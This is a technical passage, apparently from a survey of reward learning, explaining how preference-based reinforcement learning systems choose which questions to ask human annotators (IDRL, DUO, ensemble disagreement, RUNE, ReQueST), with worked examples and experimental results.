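Step 1 applies Thompson sampling to whole policies. The number of training runs depends on the number of candidates, typically three to five, not on the size of the pool.

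A policy's return is the sum of each state's reward times how often the policy visits that state. The difference between two policies is therefore

return 1 − return 2 = Σ (visits by policy 1 − visits by policy 2) × reward

For the food robot, the difference in visits is 0 for the cherry and the pear, 1 for the apple and −1 for the corn. The variance of the difference in return is therefore 0 × 9 + 0 × 9 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. An apple rating removes the apple's term and halves the variance to 1, an information gain of half a bit. IDRL gets its target from the candidate policies, whereas EPIG, the prediction-oriented rule described earlier, needs someone to name the inputs that matter.

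Lindner and colleagues give two reasons for not asking directly which policy is best. Keeping a probability for every possible policy is infeasible, and if two policies have nearly the same return, it hardly matters which is better.

The variance of the difference is only a proxy for the value of information, because it doesn't account for how far ahead one policy already is. If the apple's expected rating were 13 instead of 10, asking about it would still halve the variance, but the value of information would be 0.0004 instead of 0.40. Step 1 mostly prevents such low-value questions, because the corn route would be the best under only about 2% of the reward functions drawn and so would rarely become a candidate.

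**The exact version** uses a Gaussian process. Its variance falls by the same amount whatever the answer is, so step 3 doesn't require guessing the answer or retraining the model. This works for any question whose answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus normally distributed noise. A rating of one state has a single weight of 1, the return of a trajectory has a weight of 1 for each state, and a comparison has weights of 1 and −1. The method treats a yes-or-no preference as a very noisy measurement of the difference in reward.

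The neural version trains one network on comparisons of clips. It then treats all but the last layer as fixed and applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer's weights. It keeps training the same three candidate policies instead of starting again. The pool contains clips from the main policy and the candidates.

### How well it works

Simulated annotators answered all the questions in Lindner and colleagues' experiments. Two toy environments show where other rules lead to unhelpful questions. In a chain of 20 states, both actions move the agent to the right in the first ten, so questions about those states are of little use. In the other environment, the agent chooses between a lower path, where every state has a reward of 0.8, and an upper path, where one state has a higher reward but the average is lower. Searching for the highest reward leads to questions about the upper path,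 although the lower path is better. The same could happen with Thompson sampling on single clips, since the best clip may not come from the best policy.

In these environments and in 10 × 10 grids with scattered objects, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the other methods, although its reward model was usually less accurate than theirs when averaged over all states.

The clearest gains came in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The robot was either a "swimmer" or a four-legged "ant", and each method could ask for 20 ratings of clips. The table gives the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward:

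| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the rewards | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the rewards worked no better here than choosing them at random. Those questions were spread over the whole corridor, whereas IDRL's were first about clips near the start and then about clips farther along as the policy began to move. IDRL took about 40 hours with frequent updates, compared with two or three for the other methods. Updating the candidates only once cut this to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but made the policy much worse.

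In a driving simulator, IDRL beat ordinary information gain by only a small margin. With 1,400 comparisons on eight standard robot tasks, the neural version learned good policies faster on average than random selection or information gain. It was clearly ahead on some tasks, such as Hopper, but about equal on Walker2d and worse than random selection on HalfCheetah, even though HalfCheetah was the only task used to tune its settings. It also took about four times as long to run (80 hours against 20). IDRL therefore makes most sense when labels are expensive relative to computing.

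### When each answer has a price

So far the number of questions was fixed in advance. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, work they first presented in 2016, instead charge the agent for each reward it observes. At every step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a price c to see the reward. Its objective is

total reward − c × number of rewards observed

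Rewards that the agent doesn't observe still count towards its total, so it has to decide when to stop asking as well as what to ask.

The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. The optimal strategy is to ask for a while and then never again. If the agent doesn't ask at one step, it has the same information at the next step but less time to use an answer, so asking is even less worthwhile.

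Deciding when to stop is hard because a rule based only on the value of the next observation stops too early. Suppose option A has succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10. A will still look better whatever the next trial shows, so one more observation has no value. But if all success rates were equally likely at the start, B still has a 9% chance of being better, and a longer series of trials might show that it is.

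Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how many observations, m, it would take for the agent to change its mind. The agent continues to ask as long as

c × m < α × expected loss from settling on the current favourite now

where α is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to ask. In simulations with 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better with different prices.

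Paying for observations also makes the problem harder. The worst-case loss grows with the number of steps n as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are free to observe. For 10,000 steps, that is 464 compared with 100, up to constant factors. Testing two nearly equal options loses little reward because both are good, but when observations have a price, each test also costs c, however close the options are.

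With several states, some rewards aren't worth observing at any price. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so its reward can't affect the choice of moves. Krueger and colleagues compute the value of knowing each reward and set the number of times to ask about it to

N = k × remaining episodes × value of information / c

Here k controls how much the agent asks. If the food robot had 100 outings left, each rating took 10 points off its score and k were 1, it would ask about the apple 100 × 0.40 / 10 = 4 times, which makes sense if ratings are noisy. This method did well in an environment where most states were unavoidable. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward than a simpler rule but did worse overall because it asked so often. The simpler rule asked about every state the same number of times and used simulation to tune that number. When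 each rating in the chain took off many points, never asking did remarkably well.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) explain why Thompson sampling can't decide when to pay to observe a reward. It draws one possible environment and plans as if that environment were the true one. The agent then has nothing to learn from observing a reward, so it never pays to do so. IDRL avoids this problem because it uses Thompson sampling only to produce candidate policies and has a separate rule for choosing questions. Schulze and Evans's own planner simulates sequences of questions and what the agent would do with the answers. It was near-optimal on small problems and beat simpler rules on larger ones.

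*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents an algorithm that requests a preference only when its uncertainty about the answer exceeds a threshold. For rewards that are linear in known features, Ji, He and Gu prove that the number of questions stays below a limit proportional to d²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap between a best option and an inferior one. Halving the gap roughly quadruples this limit.

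Stopping rules also apply to assistants that can ask their users for clarification. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model proposes several actions, and the agent compares the best of them with asking a question first. The value of asking is the expected reward of acting on the answer, minus a penalty for asking. The value of acting now includes the chance that the user will correct a mistake, because a correction is informative too. The calculation includes only the next question, so the agent may also tend to stop asking early.

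### DUO

IDRL has to train several extra policies, whereas Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, use only the current one. They argue that training improves a policy using the rewards of the states and actions it visits, so the reward model needs to be accurate there. DUO stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy (close to what the current policy does), and the method applies these criteria in reverse order.

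**On-policy.** Each stored trajectory gets a score for how probable its actions are under the current policy:

score = log π(a₀ | s₀) + log π(a₁ | s₁) + …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. DUO samples trajectories in proportion to how far their scores are above the average and ignores those below it. With scores of −10, −14, −30 and −34, the average is −22, so DUO draws the first trajectory 60% of the time, the second 40% of the time, and never draws the others. An old trajectory can still be sampled if the current policy might have produced it.

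To find uncertain pairs, the system cuts the chosen trajectories into clips and pairs them at random. It discards a pair if all three ensemble members predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. In the earlier four-member example, that gap is 0.9 for the disputed pair and 0 for the tied and settled pairs.

To keep the questions diverse, a filter clusters the pairs by their predicted difference in reward at every time step and keeps the pair closest to the centre of each cluster. The number of clusters varies from round to round, so the number of questions does too.

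Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three tasks in which a simulated body walks or runs and four in which a robot arm handles objects. They compared it with PEBBLE, the training method it builds on, and with four other extensions of PEBBLE. Each result is an average over five runs with simulated, error-free answers.

| Task | Label budget | Result for DUO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 200 | Best |
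| Cheetah run | 200 | Slightly behind one rival, QPA |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | Best, close to training on the true reward |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | Best |
| Drawer open | 4,000 | Best |
| Door open | 4,000 or 5,000 (the paper gives both) | Same final success as the others, with about 2,760 labels |
| Window open | 400 | Best |

QPA also favours behaviour close to the current policy by sampling only recent trajectories, so its strong result on Cheetah run supports the same idea.

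Because the clustering filter often returns fewer questions than a round allows, DUO spreads its budget over a longer part of training. This could have explained its lead, so the researchers gave the other methods a similar schedule on Quadruped walk. All of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead. Removing any one of DUO's three components lowered its performance.

DUO also performed well with five kinds of imperfect simulated annotator, although QPA did slightly better when the annotator sometimes gave wrong answers. In a test with a real person, 150 answers were enough to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The test had only one participant, who already knew the task, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement.

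### What candidate policies can miss

IDRL finds the best policy only if that policy, or one just as good, is among its candidates. With only a few candidates, this depends partly on chance. A policy with a 10% chance of being the best is missing from five independent draws 59% of the time, and from three draws 73% of the time. New draws may include it, but only if it is plausible under the reward model and the training algorithm finds it.

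IDRL has a more serious problem when the reward model is confidently wrong. Suppose a third route leads to the pear alone, and the person would rate the pear 30. The model's expected rating is 10 with a variance of 9, which puts 30 almost seven standard deviations away, so IDRL will practically never draw a reward function under which the pear route is best. It will ask about the apple and the corn and end up with a return of about 20. Uncertainty sampling would ask about the pear among its first questions, and the answer would reveal the mistake.

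DUO is more exposed to this risk because it follows a single policy and ignores trajectories with below-average scores. If that policy is stuck in mediocre behaviour, most questions will be about variations on that behaviour.

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found that no single rule for choosing which states to label was best in every environment. They labelled the rewards of only some states in a recorded dataset, counted the others as zero and trained a policy on the result. In an environment with two rooms, labelling a random half of the states led to a return of 0.7 out of a possible 1. Methods that favoured frequently visited or promising states reached only 0.2, probably because they overlooked the rarely visited passage between the rooms. The ranking reversed in an environment with a path along a cliff. With 30% of the states labelled there, choosing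 states by how often the current policy visited them gave a return of −93, while random selection gave −1,275.

Their method has no reward model that could generalise from labelled states to others, so the differences may be smaller in systems that have one. They also searched for the best possible sets of states to label. These included states along the best routes and states from which the agent could recover after a slip, but also traps and other heavily penalised states, which good policies avoid. Some questions about bad behaviour are therefore worth asking, and a system could reserve some of its questions for clips drawn at random from everything the agent has done.

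Random questions also help if the reward model has to work in more than one environment. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best choice then, because it learns what it needs for a good policy in a single environment. If someone removes the wall in front of the pear, the robot will have a new route to consider but no rating for the pear.

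## Tests of ensemble disagreement on simulated agents

Ensemble disagreement is the easiest selection rule to add to a neural reward model, because it needs only a few extra reward models and no extra policies. Researchers have compared it with random selection on simulated robots and video games since 2017. It improved results on some tasks, made no difference on others and sometimes made results worse. A 2019 master's thesis traced much of this variation to the tasks, and most later results fit that explanation.

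### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three reward models on its own sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. They drew ten times as many clip pairs as they planned to ask about, and asked the annotator about the pairs on which the three models' predictions had the highest variance.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared choosing questions by ensemble disagreement with choosing them at random. A program that knew the true reward answered every question, preferring the clip with the higher reward and reporting a tie if the rewards were equal. The simulated robot tasks, which were hopping, walking, swimming and balancing a pole, used 700 labels per run and five runs per task. The Atari games used 5,500 labels per run and three runs per game.

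Christiano and colleagues called their method "a crude approximation" and acknowledged that it impaired performance on some tasks, but didn't name those tasks. They published the results as learning curves, without numbers for individual tasks. Clarke, who wrote the 2019 thesis, describes the same results as mixed, with improvement on some tasks and no significant difference or worse performance on others.

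An experiment with so few runs can detect only large effects. With three runs per method, the gap between two averages has to be about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant in a standard t-test at the 5% level. With five runs per method it has to be about 1.5 standard deviations, and with 20 runs about 0.6. Christiano and colleagues also noticed that training on a learned reward tended to be less stable than training on the true one, so some of the apparent gains and losses may be noise.

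The robot tasks left little room for improvement, since in the main experiments, which used disagreement, training on 700 error-free labels nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks. Results varied more across the Atari games. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 labels matched or came close to training on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agent learned more slowly but ended up near that level, and in Breakout and SpaceInvaders it never reached it.

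The follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), went back to choosing clips at random. The researchers explained that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved on random selection and had slowed the reward model's updates.

Two other experiments from 2017 had clearer results. In one, Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the start of training. The agents did poorly, and some of the Pong agents got into the endless rallies described earlier. In the other, they used single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, and found they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

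Longer clips improved the reward model more per question but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

### Clarke's tests on a balancing task

Clarke's Oxford thesis tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results. Most of the tests used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A program again answered the questions, and an ensemble of five reward models supplied the uncertainty estimates. Clarke counted how many labels the system needed before the agent reached the score at which CartPole counts as solved.

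In Clarke's first attempt, choosing questions by information gain again did no better than choosing them at random. Clarke needed 40 runs because the results varied so much. Training the reward model on more labels sometimes even produced a worse agent.

In 2017 the reward models kept training as labels came in and were never refitted from scratch. Early labels therefore had more influence than late ones, and the models may have stayed too uncertain about clips that people had only recently judged. Clarke refitted the reward model from scratch after every five labels. Over 20 runs, this reduced the number of labels needed with both information gain and random selection, but the two methods still needed about the same number. Refitting from scratch is good practice, but not doing so doesn't explain why chosen questions failed to beat random ones.

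Clarke notes that batches in the 2017 experiments contained up to 500 questions, so many questions in a batch could be near-duplicates. In CartPole, selecting questions by information gain required fewer labels with one question at a time than with batches of ten. Clarke calls this good evidence that large batches are harmful, but there were only six runs with single questions, compared with 20 with batches of ten.

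Choosing one question at a time doesn't require retraining the agent after every answer. In the later experiments, Clarke kept the computation manageable by refitting just the reward model after each label and retraining the agent only after several labels.

With both improvements in place, Clarke compared four acquisition functions: information gain, the standard deviation across the ensemble, entropy and least confidence. Clarke also tested information gain with dropout instead of the ensemble, and random selection with one reward model and with five. Over 20 runs each, none of the active methods differed significantly from random selection. Entropy and least confidence rank comparisons in the same order, so the four functions amount to only three different rules. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a better formula alone would have fixed the 2017 method, at least on a task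 like CartPole.

Perhaps the uncertainty estimates were bad, or the code had a bug. To check, Clarke drew 50 clip pairs and added 50 copies of one of them to the pool, so that just over half the pool was the same question. Random selection cannot avoid the copies, so a batch of five contains only about 3.4 different questions on average.

Selecting by information gain took about as many labels with the copies as without them, while random selection did badly (20 runs each). The estimates were therefore good enough to identify questions that the annotator had already answered. But Clarke measured a higher average information gain in the pool full of redundant questions (0.16 against 0.06, over four runs), when it should have been lower.

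CartPole may have been too easy for active learning to help. By this stage the system was solving it with around 30 labels. Clarke points to earlier work on image classification, in which selecting by information gain didn't beat random selection until about the 50th label. Before that, the model has seen so little data that its uncertainty estimates may be unreliable. If a task needs only 30 labels, the system solves it before those estimates become useful.

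Information gain also failed to beat random selection on an even easier task, in which the agent had to walk to a fixed goal in a 4 × 4 grid. An agent moving at random already got a reward in 17% of its clips. The information gain scores were also low for the first ten labels, when the reward model had the least training data. This was a single run, so it adds little to the CartPole results.

### A gridworld with lava

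The seventh explanation was that too few of the agent's clips were worth asking about. Clarke made the grid harder by placing a lava cell near the goal, with a penalty of 1 for stepping on it. About 95% of the clips from a randomly moving agent then had a return of zero, about 4% had a negative return and about 1% had a positive one.

Given these figures, two randomly drawn clips have different returns about 10% of the time, compared with 28% in the grid without lava. The other 90% of comparisons are ties. Ties carry some information, as Christiano and colleagues point out, but less when they are very common. Only about 2% of random pairs include a clip with a positive return.

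Here, unlike in the earlier tests, selecting questions by information gain or by the standard deviation across the ensemble required fewer labels than selecting them at random. Information gain again performed worse with batches of ten.

Least confidence did significantly worse than the standard deviation, which surprised Clarke. This is probably because least confidence, unlike the standard deviation, keeps selecting pairs that are known to be tied.

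The evidence is thin, however. Each result is an average over three random seeds, and Clarke also shortened the clips to a single step for this experiment, so the lava wasn't the only change. Random selection did worse with an ensemble than with one reward model, for no obvious reason, which suggests the results are noisy.

### Three conditions

Clarke concluded that the value of choosing questions depends on the task and on what the agent does:

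1. If a small number of labels is enough for a good reward model, choosing questions is unlikely to help, because the uncertainty estimates are still poor.
2. If the task needs more labels but the agent rarely does anything informative, the pool contains no good questions, and no rule can find them.
3. If the task needs more labels and informative clips are uncommon but do reach the pool, chosen questions should beat random ones.

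A simple calculation shows how much depends on the pool. Suppose the system asks 1,000 questions and draws ten candidates for each, as in 2017. Suppose also that every pair is either informative or useless, and that a perfect rule always recognises the informative ones:

| Share of informative pairs | Informative questions, random selection | Informative questions, perfect rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
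| 10% | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 |

With ten candidates per question, even a perfect rule can select at most ten times as many informative questions as random selection. That is a large advantage when 10% of the pairs are informative, but when only one pair in 10,000 is informative, both methods yield almost no information.

The racing game Enduro illustrates the second condition. An agent that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the program that answered by the true reward had little good driving to reward in its clips. Human annotators did better in the 2017 experiments because they tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent a signal to learn from.

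Clarke was unsure how far the conditions would carry over to more complex environments, and regretted using gridworlds whose rewards are much sparser than human preferences. Clarke also had to drop another environment, Acrobot, because with some random seeds the agent solved it using a reward model trained on no labels, so Clarke couldn't use it to learn anything about the choice of questions.

### Later robot-control studies

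In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) ran a stronger test of the first condition, with ten runs per task. Their method stores all the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards for that experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old behaviour. They compared random selection with two rules, ensemble disagreement and entropy, using three reward models and a program that answered without errors.

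| Task | Disagreement and entropy compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| Quadruped (a four-legged robot walks) | Better |
| Walker, Cheetah | No extra gain |
| Drawer close, window open | Little difference |
| Door open, button press, sweep into, drawer open | Generally better |

Lee and colleagues describe the tasks without a gain as relatively simple, which fits Clarke's first condition. That description would be weak evidence if made after seeing the results, but the label budgets give it some independent support. The "sweep into" and "drawer open" tasks had budgets of 25,000 or 50,000 labels, while the other manipulation tasks had at most 10,000. The three walking and running tasks all had a budget of 1,400, so their budgets don't show which were harder.

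Entropy's attraction to noisy answers did no harm in these tests, because the program made no mistakes.

Other parts of the method also made a large difference on Quadruped. Recalculating old rewards significantly improved performance, and a period of exploration before the first question improved it further. In a separate demonstration, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip by answering 50 questions themselves. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 answers to teach it a series of backflips. The demonstration didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how much the choice of questions contributed.

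Studies from 2026 report gains of very different sizes. *LEMUR* (2026) trains agents for several teachers whose preferences conflict. It selected the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates, the same ratio as in 2017, and found only a modest gain. Random selection achieved most of the possible return. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more than which clips it showed, which resembles the 2017 difference between clips and single frames.

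Zhou and Biyik repeated their comparison of uncertainty estimators, described earlier, choosing questions by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain. Information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. When questions were chosen by disagreement or entropy, the two best estimators, Preference EKF and MCMC, did no better than with random questions.

Zhou and Biyik's results don't fit the first condition neatly. Clarke expected estimates to be poor until about the 50th label, but choosing questions by information gain clearly helped the ensemble with only 60 questions, starting from eight labelled pairs. One possible reason is that the pool held 150,000 pairs from recorded behaviour, far more than ten per question. Another is that Zhou and Biyik scored how well the reward model predicted preferences, whereas Clarke counted the labels needed for a good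 policy.

Choosing questions by disagreement also seems to have worked well on recorded behaviour in an older method that *OPRIDE* (2026) uses as a baseline. The researchers ran the older method with disagreement-based questions because that version performed best.

The largest gap by far is in *SPEAR* (2026), where a robot arm learns to open a drawer. Random selection led to a final success rate of 14.0%, with a spread of 15.9 points, while choosing pairs that were easy to tell apart led to 69.7%. A rule that combined this with informativeness did best. The labels came from a program that imitates a vision-language model (one that interprets images as well as text) and may decline to answer when two clips look too similar. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding questions that would get no answer, so the result provides little evidence about ensemble disagreement. It does suggest adding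 to Clarke's third condition that the annotator must be able to judge the informative pairs in the pool.

The swimmer and ant experiments by Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rule also has to select for information that affects the policy. Choosing questions by information gain about the rewards did no better there than choosing at random, although the pool contained useful questions.

Clarke also left open whether ten random candidates per question are enough to catch rare but informative pairs, and worried that scoring every possible pair would take too long. *UBP2* (2026) does score every pair in the agent's stored experience, and favours those that combine a promising prediction with an uncertain reward. This takes less computation than one might expect from the number of pairs, because each reward model evaluates every clip only once. A full ranking could find the one clip in 10,000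 that shows a car overtaking in Enduro, provided the agent has overtaken a car at least once.

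## Producing behaviour worth asking about

If the pool contains no clips worth asking about, it needs different ones. Candidate clips can come from the policy's ordinary runs, from exploration that takes the agent to states where the reward model is unsure, or from a program that constructs behaviour specifically for human feedback.

### Varied runs from several policies

Using ordinary runs takes no extra work, because the agent has to train anyway, but these runs are often alike. Many robot policies are deterministic, unlike language models, which can give several different answers to one prompt. If a robot with a deterministic policy crosses the same room twice, it takes the same route and there is nothing to compare. People can compare clips from different rooms instead, but those clips differ in much more than the robot's driving.

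De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, trained four navigation policies to take different routes to the same goal. They added a term to the loss of each policy i:

diversity term = −κ × (d/8 + 1/4) × Σⱼ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

Here aᵢ is policy i's action (its speed and turning rate), d is the distance to the goal in metres, and κ sets the strength. Minimising the loss pushes the four policies' actions apart, about four times as strongly at 8 metres from the goal as on arrival, so the routes spread out and then converge. Some policies varied their actions by driving in loops, which required a separate penalty. With κ at the chosen value, the four policies reached the goal 91% of the time, compared with 94% for a single ordinary policy. Raising κ slightly above that value made the success rate drop quickly.

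A simulated annotator always preferred the route that stayed farther from a person in the room. Before any questions, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.2 metres. After 15 questions and retraining, it averaged 3.2 metres with EnQuery and 2.5 metres with randomly drawn four-second clips from one policy. After 60 questions, it averaged 2.1 metres with EnQuery and 2.7 metres with the random clips. EnQuery's questions showed whole routes instead of short clips, so its early lead may not come from variety alone. EnQuery's diversity term also favours any difference between routes, even one that the reward model can already judge.

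### Exploring where the reward models disagree

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, aim the exploration at what the reward model doesn't know. Their method, RUNE, pays the agent a bonus for disagreement within the ensemble:

training reward = r̄(s, a) + βₜ × σ(s, a)

Here r̄ is the average of the members' predicted rewards, σ is their standard deviation, and βₜ sets the size of the bonus at training step t. It fades according to

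βₜ = β₀ (1 − ρ)ᵗ

Liang and colleagues set β₀ to 0.05 and tried values of ρ from 0.001 to 0.00001, so the bonus weight halves every 700 steps at the fastest setting and every 69,000 at the slowest. Without this schedule, the agent would keep pursuing uncertain states when it should be perfecting the task. Disagreement also tends to shrink on its own as labels come in.

Suppose three reward models give watering a plant rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, and all give shelving a book 0.21. The rewards for watering have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so with the full bonus its training reward is 0.224 and the robot prefers it to shelving. Clips of watering then enter the pool, where a person can judge them. If nobody does, the robot prefers shelving again once β has halved twice. Predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus never gets much above 0.05 per step and mostly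 affects choices between behaviours with similar predicted rewards.

In the experiments, a program answered without errors and a simulated robot arm learned to handle objects. Both versions of the system chose their questions by ensemble disagreement, so the gains in this table come from the behaviour in the pool (and from any other benefit of exploring):

| Task | Labels | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus |
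|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

The bonus never lowered the final success rate, but each figure is an average over only five runs. For "door close", the spread without the bonus was 40 points, which four complete successes and one complete failure would produce, so the 20-point gain may be due to a single run.

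A comparison of RUNE with three other bonuses gives better evidence that the target of the exploration matters. The other bonuses favour states that are new or hard to predict, regardless of reward. All three made the agent learn faster than it did without a bonus, but RUNE was faster still on every task compared. On "door open", RUNE's reward model also ended up closer to the true reward.

*How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* proposes collecting exploratory trajectories before asking people any questions. It proves that, when rewards are linear in a set of features, this approach needs fewer labels than earlier algorithms to find the best policy.

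All of these methods require the agent to perform the behaviour that people will be asked about. If nobody has labelled a clip of the tidying robot handling a vase, RUNE may reward the robot for handling one. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real living room the robot could break the vase.

### Composing trajectories in a learned simulator

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by asking about behaviour that never happened. Their method is called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization:

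1. Record behaviour in the environment, without any rewards, and train an environment model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Use this model to compute imagined trajectories, and optimise them for each of four aims.
3. Ask a person to label every step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Refit the reward model, an ensemble of four classifiers. Each class has a fixed reward, such as 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe.
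5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
6. Only then deploy an agent, which plans its actions using the two models.

Step 2 searches for the trajectory with the highest value of

J(trajectory) + λ log p(trajectory)

J is the score for one of the aims, p is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and λ determines how much realism counts. In a car-racing game seen from above, the four aims led to recognisably different queries:

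| Aim | Typical query in the racing game | What a label can correct |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | The boundary between good and bad |
| High predicted reward | The car follows the road through a bend | Bad behaviour that the model rates highly |
| Low predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as it can | Missing or mistaken ideas of danger |
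| Novelty | The car stands still | Gaps that the ensemble's disagreement misses |

**High disagreement** is the average divergence of each classifier from the ensemble's average prediction. This equals BALD's information gain with three labels instead of two, averaged over the trajectory's steps.

Searching for behaviour with **high predicted reward** is meant to find mistakes that an agent would exploit. In a navigation task, the good states in the first reward model's training data all lay up and to the right of the start, so the model predicted even higher reward for going farther that way. The search therefore produced positions in the far corner, well past the goal. The annotator labelled them neutral, which removed the error before any agent could act on it.

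**Low predicted reward** is a useful search target because examples of bad behaviour are scarce. An agent that tries to earn reward avoids whatever its reward model rates badly, so its clips rarely show danger and the reward model gets few labels for it. Suppose the tidying robot's reward model has learned from one label that knocking over a vase is unsafe. A search for the lowest predicted reward may then produce two simulated trajectories, one in which the robot drives into a cabinet of glasses and one in which it pushes a cushion off the sofa, without breaking anything real. A person labels the first unsafe and the second neutral. After training on these labels, the reward model rates driving into the cabinet as unsafe and no longer gives pushing the cushion the same rating.

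This search needs an initial idea of what is dangerous. In the navigation task, the early queries were spread fairly evenly over the map, and the low-reward ones clustered inside a trap only after a few rounds of labels. Reddy and colleagues include this aim because it balances the training data, which would otherwise contain very few unsafe states. They don't claim that the aim approximates the value of information.

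**Novelty** favours trajectories far from all those labelled so far. It is a safeguard for the early rounds, when disagreement is still a poor indicator of what the reward model has yet to learn.

### What composing added

In the 2019 experiments, Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that used questions about real behaviour in the training environment. One baseline produced this behaviour by following the policy that was best under the current reward model, and the other by acting at random. Simulated annotators answered all the questions, and the experiments used three random seeds.

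The navigation task had a goal and a trap in opposite parts of a square. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it during testing. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models recognised none, and their agents entered the trap 75% of the time. But the task practically guaranteed this result, because a ReQueST query could place the agent anywhere on the map, while the baselines' queries could cover only places their agents had reached by moving through it.

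When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. Its advantage in that experiment depended on the agent facing situations that ordinary training doesn't reach. The racing game is stronger evidence because ReQueST did better even though training and test conditions were the same. It did better mainly because the baselines' queries were too similar to one another and seldom showed the car off the road.

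A further comparison separates the effect of the four aims from the effect of using an environment model. In the racing game, random samples from the same model led to much worse driving than optimised ones. In navigation and handwritten digit recognition, the main drawback of random samples was that they required more labels. The aims that mattered varied by task. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most in the racing game, while in navigation only leaving out the disagreement queries hurt it.

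### Human contractors in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated annotators with people. The agent saw a 3D arena from its own viewpoint and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions not to fall off, and recordings of their exploration trained the environment model. Judging imagined clips took only ten hours. One contractor watched each clip and drew a curve of how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The other 200 were optimised, half for high predicted reward and half for low.

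The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all were contractors' mistakes during the recordings.

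In another version, the distance between two movable blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent, whose reward model came from people's curves, could do the task.

These results show that the whole procedure can work with human data, but they provide little evidence on whether the choice of questions mattered. Rahtz and colleagues didn't compare the 200 optimised clips with 200 more random ones, and performance levelled off at around 250 clips out of 700.

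### Unreadable and unrealistic queries

The 1992 attempt to compose handwritten characters failed because people couldn't recognise them, and imagined video has a similar problem. In the racing game, optimised trajectories were incomprehensible even with a large λ. Reddy and colleagues fixed this by starting each trajectory from a real recorded state and keeping every later step close to the environment model's predictions. Such restrictions may exclude the most informative situations, because those may be improbable. In the navigation task, ReQueST needed queries about places that the agent would not normally reach.

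In the 3D arena, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into jumbled colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a zero when they couldn't see what was happening, so unreadable stretches entered the training data as neutral behaviour. More recordings made the clips clearer only up to a point, and Rahtz and colleagues suspected that the design of their environment model was the main limit.

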